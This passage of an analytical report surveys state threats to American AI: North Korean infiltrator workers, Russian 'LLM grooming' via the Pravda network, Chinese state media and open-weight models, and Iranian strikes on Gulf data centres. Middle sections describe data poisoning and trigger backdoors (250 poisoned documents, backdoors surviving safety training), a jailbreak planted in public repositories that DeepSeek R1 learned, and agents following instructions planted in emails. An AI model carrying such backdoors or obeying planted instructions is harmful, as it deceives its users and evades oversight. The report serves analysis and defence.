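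Workers hired for their salaries could still be used for theft later, because they answer to military and intelligence bodies that can order them to copy files. The theft from the Californian contractor shows that workers' access can be used to obtain military technology, though prosecutors did not say whether anyone had ordered the theft. North Korea could also run a stolen model itself. A model of one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would barely fit in the memory of a single server with eight H200 chips. Smuggling one such server is much easier than smuggling enough for training. Most newly hired programmers can't reach the weights, however, so a worker would need a promotion, a careless colleague or help from hackers.

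A sale to another state is the most speculative possibility. North Korea needs money, and a frontier model would be worth far more than a salary. Russia and China are potential buyers, since Gabbard told Congress that North Korea's partnership with Russia was growing and that it had taken steps to improve ties with China. These facts establish only a motive and an opportunity, but none of the prosecutions above involved an alleged sale of AI secrets to another government. China also has capable hackers of its own, so it may not need to buy from North Korea.

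A worker who took a job at an AI developer for the wages can still steal its code. Once caught, the worker no longer risks losing those wages by stealing.

### Checks on applicants and devices

In 2024 KnowBe4, an American cybersecurity training company, hired a North Korean who had used a stolen identity and an AI-altered photo to pass a background check and four video interviews. When the worker's new laptop began loading malicious software, monitoring software raised an alarm, and security staff isolated the machine within about half an hour. The company said the worker had reached none of its data. The monitoring might have missed a worker who did the job without loading malicious software.

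Checks before hiring can work too. *New North Korean AI Hiring Scheme Targets US Companies* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a suspected North Korean operative with a stolen identity and an AI-written résumé failed to get into another security company in 2025. Both employers specialise in security, so an ordinary company would probably do worse. Companies can publicise only the attempts they notice.

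The FBI suggests asking applicants "soft questions" about their location and identity, according to Hughes in *FBI claims North Korean workers are hacking the US companies*. This takes little effort, but a prepared applicant, or one with an AI tool suggesting answers, may still pass. Requiring new staff to collect their laptop in person and show identification would be a stronger check, since it defeats both altered video and the laptop farm. It still fails if the helper is the applicant, as with Minh Vong, a Maryland man who got jobs at 13 companies under his own name and let someone overseas do the work.

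In-person checks are hardest on honest remote workers who live far away, have a disability or care for a relative. They also add to the cost of hiring. At an assumed $1,000 per trip, the checks would pay for themselves if one new remote worker in 125 was North Korean, based on the clean-up cost of about $125,000 per company in Knoot's case. Based on the roughly $16,000 per company in Prince's case, it would have to be one in 16. Few employers hire North Koreans that often, but a frontier developer could lose much more than the cost of a clean-up, so it has good reason to pay for the trips. A rule based on nationality would be a poor substitute because these workers claim to be American.

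Monitoring laptops can expose an honest employee's private messages, and someone who travels or uses privacy software may look suspicious. A company can reduce the intrusion by watching for unapproved remote-control software and large transfers of code instead of recording everything on the screen. Weak checks also harm honest people: in Knoot's case, employers reported most of the wages to the tax authorities under the real Andrew M.'s name.

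Fake employers call for other measures. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. He also wants companies to promise not to punish staff who report a malware infection from a job interview, since an employee who was secretly looking for work has a reason to stay quiet. Both measures are inexpensive and impose little burden.

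Tighter checks may also push the workers elsewhere. Okta's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, suggests that greater awareness and joint efforts by governments and companies to disrupt the scheme may be one reason the workers increasingly seek jobs outside the United States and the technology industry. About 27% of the targets in Okta's data were organisations outside the United States, The Record reported. An American AI developer that screens its own staff carefully could therefore still give a North Korean worker access through a foreign supplier.

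## Tampering with what models learn and say, from Russia and China

A foreign state can influence an American model without placing a worker at the developer or its suppliers, by publishing material online for models to learn from or for chatbots to find. Most chatbots now search the web before answering questions about the news. Russian propagandists have tried this on a large scale. China's influence comes more from its control of Chinese-language media and from the models its companies give away.

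### Propaganda, poisoning and backdoors

The easiest method is to flood the web with propaganda for chatbots to find, which requires websites but no access to the developer. When a chatbot repeats a false article it found through a web search, the model itself is unchanged, so the falsehood should disappear from its answers once searches stop returning such articles. The repetition is fairly easy to notice because the chatbot often cites the page and anyone can ask it the same question.

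In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that the access an attacker needs depends on the stage of training. Pre-training data comes largely from the public web, so an outsider can try to poison it, but can't control whether the material gets past the developer's filters or has the desired effect. Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider, who can also study the filters. Developers can screen data before training and keep records of where it came from. If poisoning gives a model a general political slant, testers can find it by asking the model many political questions.

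A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase. For example, a coding model could write unsafe programs only for one defence contractor. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor. Someone with access to the developer's servers could also replace the finished model with an altered copy. The developer can detect that by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. A backdoor learned in training is much harder to notice, because the model behaves normally in any test that lacks the trigger.

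### The Pravda network

In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. Researchers call them the Pravda network. VIGINUM identified the administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Danshyna's *Don’t ask ChatGPT*. That doesn't establish who in Moscow, if anyone, directs the sites.

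The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network's main goal was probably to manipulate AI rather than to reach human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). This tactic became known as "LLM (large language model) grooming".

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the best-known test in March 2025. It put 15 of the network's false claims to ten leading chatbots, wording each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of the 450 answers. The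 chatbots debunked the claims in another 48% and were inconclusive in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

An academic test the following month found a much lower rate. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts to four chatbots, asking each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. The study is smaller than the number of answers suggests, because they came from only 52 pairings of a prompt with a chatbot, and three of the four chatbots hardly varied when asked the same thing again.

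Alyukov and colleagues blamed data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. All 34 references to Pravda sites came from narrowly worded prompts, and none came from the three prompts about claims the press had widely debunked. A chatbot that searches for an obscure allegation may find only the site that invented it. The researchers saw little evidence of successful grooming and warned that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

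The two explanations conflict less than the argument over them suggests. Propaganda can fill a data void only if somebody writes it, and a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids, whether or not its owners intend it to. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void artificially. Their evidence shows how the falsehoods reach users, mostly through live searches on obscure topics, more clearly than it shows what the network's owners intended.

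### Why the measurements disagree

Researchers ran several larger or more varied tests in 2026, and their results vary as widely as the earlier ones. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, using false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covered only topics known to be data voids. In the largest test, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

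| Test | Size | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 450 answers | Repeated the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Supported the false claim | 5% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 30 questions | Failed to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 models, 3,000 answers | Supported or amplified the claim | About 17% |
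| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 2 models, 128 answers each | Repeated the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Matched a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. Choosing questions because they are likely to make a chatbot err raises the rate, and in Greene and Shapiro's own data, the rate falls further when the questions don't come from propaganda themes. They mainly attribute the alarming results of earlier work to its small scale, but a small sample makes a result noisier, not higher.

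The testers also differed in what they counted as repeating a claim. The Global Disinformation Index included answers that repeated a claim but added that nobody had confirmed it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers counted as repeating it, and the French model Mistral Large did so in 20%. About a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of all Claude's presented the claim as true. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, Mistral gave answers ranging from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

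The Insider reported on a study in which 18% of chatbot answers cited Russian state-linked sources. The share ranged from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for manipulative ones. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, found that major AI platforms cite propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. A citation is weak evidence of harm, since a chatbot may cite a page to debunk it.

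The average also depends on which chatbots are tested. In a NewsGuard audit in August 2025, the rate at which chatbots spread false news claims ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's model, according to The Decoder. The overall rate had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. NewsGuard attributes the increase to chatbots gaining live web search and no longer refusing to answer, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. In 2024 they had declined 31% of the questions.

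None of these figures measures how often real people encounter propaganda. If one question in a thousand concerned a data void, and a chatbot got a third of those wrong, one answer in 3,000 would contain a falsehood of this kind. The real share is unknown outside the companies. What people would use instead of a chatbot also matters. On the same claims, NPR found that chatbots challenged the falsehood more often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results challenged it least often.

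Blocking known propaganda sites does not necessarily stop a model from agreeing with their false claims. When the Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers for which those sites appeared in its search results fell from 30 out of 34 to one. Yet Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before, possibly because other sites had repeated them. Developers can also filter training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network from the training data of a European open-weight model. This prevents the model from learning the articles in training, but not from finding them later in a search.

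The Pravda network is a serious attempt at manipulation that seems to have had a modest effect, mostly on obscure topics. American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment has no meaningful discussion of AI disinformation, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The omission is poor evidence that the threat has shrunk, because the Trump administration had already dismantled much of the government's work on disinformation.

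### What Chinese state media does to American models

China's government controls what Chinese newspapers and websites publish, and developers train models on that material, so China can influence models without building a network for the purpose. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

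The audits for that study date from 2023 and 2024. One of its researchers, Messing, has since tested newer models and found that they complete state media phrases from memory at substantially higher rates. This result gives no reason to think the problem has gone away, although a model can remember a slogan without endorsing it. In July 2026 NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, attribute the gap to the different sources and systems the chatbots use in each language.

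Beijing censored its press long before chatbots existed, so much of this influence is probably a by-product of controlling its own citizens. Waight and colleagues worry that states will now see another reason to control the media.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data. If that share were one document in 100,000, the attacker would need 10,000 documents in a training set of one billion, and 100,000 in a set ten times larger. Larger models train on more data, so they would be harder to poison.

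In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and other institutions mixed poisoned documents into the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared in its input. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. This is probably because the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, so the clean data does little to counteract what the model learns from them.

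Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models, which found that larger models learn harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. In another experiment they cite, researchers gave an AI judge an exact description of how an attack on post-training data worked, and it still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

Ordinary propaganda articles don't pair a consistent trigger with a hidden behaviour, so comparing the Pravda network's volume with the threshold is misleading. The network publishes 250 articles in less than an hour, which puts it far past the threshold by volume alone.

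The experiments also differ from an attack on a frontier model in several ways. Z.AI's GLM-5.4 is more than 50 times the size of the largest model in the 250-document experiment. The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters without knowing what the filters look for. A frontier model then goes through long post-training, which might weaken the backdoor. It is also much easier to teach a model to produce gibberish than to insert subtle flaws into code, and the attacker would still have to get the trigger into the finished model's input at the right moment.

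At least one attempt appears to have succeeded outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne report that DeepSeek's R1 picked up the text in training, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. The case shows that one person can do something like this without inside access. However, the target was a Chinese model, and the person responsible was a jailbreaking hobbyist who publicised the result, which a spy service would not do.

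### Whether states are the likeliest culprits

Banerjee and Aarne argue that states are the most likely to secretly tamper with models. States have a motive, because a backdoor in a model that American agencies or arms makers use could help them spy or commit sabotage. They can also pay for long operations and recruit insiders. Other attackers look less likely because criminals can earn more from ransomware, terrorists mostly lack the skill, and an insider acting alone risks prison for little gain.

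The argument also relies on two precedents: Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and Triton, which attacked the safety systems of an industrial plant. They show that states will sabotage important technology, but most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, so it is weak evidence of how the four adversaries would act. A closer precedent is the SolarWinds operation of 2020, in which Russia's SVR hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the SVR chose a much smaller number to spy on. A backdoored coding model would work in a similar way.

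There appears to be no public case of a state planting a backdoor in an American frontier model, but this is only limited reassurance because a good backdoor would go undetected. The strong motive and precedent for such tampering suggest who would be responsible if it occurred, but they are much weaker evidence that it has occurred. States also have reasons to hold back. A spy service can't be sure that poisoned web pages will work, and it risks retaliation if anyone traces them back to it. Stealing passwords from a contractor is a more dependable way to get into its systems.

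Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks that only make a model worse unlikely for now, because AI isn't yet central enough to weapons development, but they think that could change soon. Developers have reason to prepare early because they can't go back and record where their data came from once a model has shipped.

### American companies that run Chinese models

A Chinese developer could influence American AI through the models that American companies download from it, without slipping anything into American training data. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026).

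On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese open-weight models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer support, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Airbnb's assistant, built on Qwen, handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

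The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that such models are already widely used across the economy, though much of this use is hard to track. It attributed their popularity to price, customisation and near-frontier performance, and acknowledged that no American open-weight model competes at the same price. The chairmen also described the free release of models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Beijing does promote open models as policy, but that doesn't make it irrational or unlawful for a company to choose Qwen, and winning customers with a cheaper product is ordinary competition. The security question is whether the models contain something their users would reject if they knew about it.

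In September 2025 NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. In June 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, which an attacker could plant in an email that the agent reads.

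These results are good reasons for a company to be careful, but they aren't evidence of sabotage. A model that can be jailbroken has had too little safety training, a common fault in models that developers build quickly and cheaply. The political slant also has a public explanation, since Chinese regulations require developers to restrict politically sensitive content, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Much of the slant consists of refusals to answer. These were the main reason Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time in an August 2026 audit, compared with 24% for Western chatbots (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*).

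In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious security flaws when the request mentioned a subject the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. This resembles a backdoor, but CrowdStrike thought it was probably an accidental effect of political training. That is plausible, since a spy service would gain little from a trigger that any journalist might type. The flaws are just as dangerous if they are accidental, and standard coding tests would not have revealed them.

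Defenders of open-weight models reply that a company can inspect the weights and run them on its own machines. The second point is strong. Airbnb runs Qwen on infrastructure in the United States, so Alibaba should have no access to the conversations and no way to change the model or switch it off. A company that uses a Chinese developer's online service has none of these protections.

Nobody can inspect a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, but a company can test the exact file it will use, as often as it likes, and retrain it. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 in 2025 to answer questions that the original refused. Testing and retraining work on a bias that testers can see, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger could survive both. Anthropic showed in 2024 that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors the company had planted in its own models.

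A hidden flaw in a model that summarises support cases could do limited damage, but the same flaw in a coding model could end up in the software of thousands of customers. Qwen3-Coder, which did worst in tests by the government contractor Booz Allen, already ships inside several widely used programming tools, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. The Department of War and some other agencies have barred Chinese models from government systems.

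The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Replacing a model is usually easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers, because a company can switch its software to another model and redo the customisation. The House Homeland Security Committee says this can take months in some cases. The comparison is stronger where nobody knows that a product contains a Chinese model, which can happen because people rename and adapt downloaded models and build them into other products. A requirement to record which models a product contains would address this problem at little cost, and would let companies keep using Qwen where a hidden flaw could do little harm.

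## Iranian attacks on data centres

In 2026 Iran attacked data centres belonging to an American company. Such attacks are not entirely new, since Russia targeted a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile in 2022. A physical attack can stop every model in the building, whereas tampering changes what a model does but leaves it running. The attacker does not gain technology as a thief would, but the owner loses the use of the chips until it can repair or replace them. Attacks also raise the price of computing power, because companies pay more for insurance, protection and spare capacity.

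### The attacks from March to July 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on 1 March, Shahed drones, which are cheap and explode on impact, hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). AWS rents computers to much of the world's business. The drones started fires and knocked out banking apps across the region.

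AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" the two Emirati sites and that another had damaged a site in Bahrain by exploding nearby (The National, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to put out the fires caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility (Haranas, 2026), so AWS and the Guard agree on the main facts, which is unusual in this war.

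The evidence for the later attacks is weaker. In April the Guard said it had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon facility in Bahrain. Dubai denied the Oracle strike. Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a telecoms company that works with AWS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

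A ceasefire in April halted the fighting, but by July the two sides were attacking each other again. On 21 July the Guard said it had "attacked and destroyed" the core of Amazon's data centre in Bahrain, in retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. AWS did not confirm this on its public status page, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) treated the attack as real and reported that satellite images showed extensive damage. But a drone had already damaged the Bahrain operation in March, so the images don't show how much of the damage the July missiles caused.

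The Guard's claims are poor evidence. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the Guard falsely claimed on 30 July to have killed several American officers and destroyed three F-35 fighter jets. Iran probably struck the Bahrain site in July, but the claim that the site was destroyed comes from the Guard.

On 15 September AWS said it could not restore its Bahrain operation and had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that customers had not already moved, as quoted in Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). It had also given up on one of its three Emirati zones, which are groups of data centres designed to fail independently, and was still working on the other two. It said most customers in the Emirates had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data that was still accessible, and that it was replacing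 the damaged infrastructure, but it gave no date for restoring service.

Iran has since threatened further attacks. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, warned that American technology sites across the region would become targets if Iran were attacked again, according to *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. On 30 November he told CNN that striking the AI data centres under construction in the region would cause an American crisis "even worse than the 1929 crisis", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*.

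### Banks, soldiers and AI models

The services that AWS lost in March supported businesses, financial institutions and government bodies. There is no public evidence that anyone was training a frontier model at the damaged sites. Amazon's largest known cluster for Anthropic, with nearly half a million chips, is in Indiana. The attacks therefore hurt ordinary cloud customers in the Gulf far more than American AI research.

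It is harder to say whether the attacks hurt the American military. Responsible Statecraft, citing press reports, says that American forces used Claude to make intelligence assessments and identify targets in the campaign against Iran, and that Claude runs on AWS. It concludes that the cloud hosting Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. That is true of AWS as a company, but it doesn't show that military work ran in the buildings Iran hit. AWS has data centres on several continents and can run a customer's work in any of them. The American military has not disclosed whether the attacks disrupted its operations.

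After the July strike, Iran's Revolutionary Guard justified attacking Amazon by saying that the company provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon does share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Early in the war, the Guard published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir.

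Responsible Statecraft, a Quincy Institute publication that generally argues for American military restraint, attributes the strikes to choices made in Washington and the Gulf. To obtain American chips, which need an export licence, the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain had to give up Chinese technology. Washington then used commercial cloud services in its military operations. G42 became one of two non-American companies on Iran's target list. This explains why Iran chose these targets but does not settle whether it was entitled to attack them.

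Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may target a building only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the treaty, but most governments and lawyers accept this test as binding on everyone. A building that serves both soldiers and banks can meet it. Even then, the attack is illegal if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers disagree about whether losing access to data or a banking app counts as such harm.

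The test applies to a particular building, so a contract with Amazon's headquarters isn't enough to meet it. An attacker will rarely know what is running inside. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that data centres "don't carry a sticker" announcing military data. Iran can therefore easily claim that a site is military, and the claim is hard to disprove. Iran has not published any evidence about the Bahrain site that outsiders could check.

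Iran's other explanations weaken its legal case. On the usual view, retaliation for an attack on a power plant doesn't make a civilian building a lawful target. Rezaei's threat is even harder to defend legally, because he justified it by the damage to American families' investments, which isn't a military advantage. But Washington is badly placed to complain about economic targeting, because it has long argued that industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports, can be lawful targets, a broader view than most of its allies take. According to CNN, it also struck an Iranian data centre during the war, which raises the same legal questions.

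### What it now costs to build in the Gulf

The largest remaining target is a campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building with American companies. It is meant to draw five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

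That report, based on six anonymous sources, said the Emirates would probably spread the later phases across the country instead of building everything on one ten-square-mile site. Officials were considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. They were also adding interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details, which doesn't really contradict the sources. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete by 8 December.

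If the Emirates spread the campus across five sites of one gigawatt each, an attacker who destroyed one would remove a fifth of the capacity. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, each site could still run some 500,000 modern chips, so splitting the campus this way need not prevent large training runs. The extra cost would mostly come from building separate power supplies, cooling and air defences for each site.

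Data centres are expensive to defend because the attacker's weapons are cheap. At Stargate UAE's price per megawatt, 200 megawatts of capacity costs about $6 billion. Outside estimates put a Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000, so a thousand of them would cost less than 1% as much as the buildings and chips. Philip Wray, who runs property insurance at MSIG USA, told CNN that little can be done to harden what are essentially giant warehouses. Thick concrete and burial would help, but cooling equipment and power lines would still have to reach the surface.

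OpenAI's future as a tenant is uncertain. In its reply in The Straits Times, OpenAI said it was making "good progress" with the Emirates but did not say how much of the campus it would use. In November it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public-sector uses of AI, while Gulf funds reportedly discussed joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. OpenAI evidently isn't leaving the country, but it could sell software to the government and take its money without putting its most valuable chips within range of Iranian missiles.

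Joe Macejak, of the insurance broker Marsh, told CNN that some clients were reconsidering projects and that some insurers would not accept certain risks. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners need separate cover or must bear the loss themselves. Higher premiums raise the price of computing power even at sites that nobody attacks.

There are still good reasons to build abroad. Gulf governments have money, land and energy, and American data centres there give those governments a reason not to buy from China. Building at home has also become harder because protests against data centres have spread across the United States (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). And computing power is scarce enough that refusing to build in risky places would slow the industry.

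The case against building AI data centres in the Gulf is strongest for work that a developer can't easily move. A service that answers questions can switch to another region if copies of the model and the customers' data exist there, which is roughly what most AWS customers did. An interrupted training run can restart from a saved copy, but only if the developer has tens of thousands of spare chips elsewhere. A sensible compromise would be to serve Gulf customers from Gulf sites and keep the largest training runs at home. The developer would still have to place frontier model weights in the region and protect them from theft as well as attack.

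Rezaei's prediction of another 1929 looks far-fetched. Amazon alone planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, about seven times the value of the whole first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. AWS took in a record $42.2 billion in the second quarter while its Gulf operations were in ruins. Markets might fall further than these figures suggest if investors came to doubt the wider AI boom, but Iran could not destroy much of American computing power by attacking data centres in the Gulf.

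### Sabotage as a way to stop a rival's AI

Iran attacked data centres to hurt an enemy in a war. A state might also attack them in peacetime, to stop a rival from building AI that would let it dominate everyone else. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat could restrain the great powers. They called the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other. Under MAIM, a state doesn't try to race ahead because it expects its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing.

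In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already explained why a state might take such a risk. Suppose the United States were close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. If that AI could disable China's or Russia's nuclear forces, those countries could no longer deter an American attack. They would see the project as a threat to their survival and would have to act before it was finished. A limited strike on data centres or chip factories, using conventional weapons or hacking, might seem less likely to bring nuclear retaliation and therefore worth the risk.

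Such a government would have to weigh the risk of its rival's dominance against the risk of war, roughly as follows. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project gives it lasting dominance, *s* the chance that an attack prevents this, and *q* the chance that the attack starts a major war. If the government considers dominance by the rival and a major war equally bad, an attack makes sense only when *s* × *p* is greater than *q*. If an attack had a 50% chance of stopping the project and a 10% chance of starting a major war, *p* would have to be above 20%.

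The government first needs enough visibility into the project to estimate *p*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says visibility is probably high at present, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result, and a smaller cluster is easier to hide. Satellite images also can't show what a model can do. A spy service would need people or software inside the company to tell a dangerous project from a large but ordinary one.

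The ability to sabotage a project determines *s*, and it conflicts with protecting model weights. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and damage the project. American developers are under pressure to keep out states too. If they succeeded, hacking would become less useful and a worried rival might turn to missiles. Destroying buildings leaves the research methods and any backup copies of the weights intact, so an attack may only delay the project.

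The weakest premise is that both states will show restraint. The racing state has to stop when threatened and believe that stopping will keep it safe, while the attacker has to limit itself to projects that really endanger it. AI improves in steps, and nobody has agreed which step justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. A government might therefore bomb a harmless project, or wait too long because it doubts its own evidence. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that states should say in advance what would trigger sabotage, and build data centres far from cities so that strikes would kill fewer people. These measures would help, but they rely on communication between rivals who distrust each other.

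Barnett and Scher expect such a regime to slow AI development and limit misuse, but they rate the risk of war under it as high. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an internationally agreed halt instead. Katzke and Futerman also favour cooperation, because they see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather that nobody raced and races only if it expects the others to. If they are right, inspections showing that nobody is racing would remove the reason to race or attack. Governments would still have to let inspectors into their most secret laboratories.

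The Gulf attacks provide little evidence that MAIM works, because Iran hit commercial cloud sites in retaliation for a military campaign, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The attacks also provide little evidence about whether a peacetime strike would start a war, since the fighting had already begun. Iran's later threats do resemble deterrence, but Rezaei threatened the data centres to deter military strikes rather than AI development.

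The attacks are better evidence of ability. Cheap drones put sites out of service for more than six months, and Iran found the location of a project that its builders had not made public. This supports the claim that data centres are vulnerable, at least within range of a hostile country. A strike on Indiana would be far harder to carry out and much more provocative. The attacks also showed how companies and governments can reduce the damage. Most AWS customers in the Emirates moved elsewhere, and the Emirates began planning to disperse and bury its new sites. If the United States and China dispersed and buried their own data centres, sabotage would be less likely to succeed, and each would find it harder to see what the other was building.

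## How the four states use American models in hacking and propaganda

Iran attacked American data centres in 2026, but some Iranians were also using American models. One used Anthropic's Claude to help track United States warships in the region, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The user collected ship and aircraft transponder codes, names from the captions of public military photographs, and details of known flaws in shipboard communications equipment. The same account was also used to design surveillance software for Iranian state systems.

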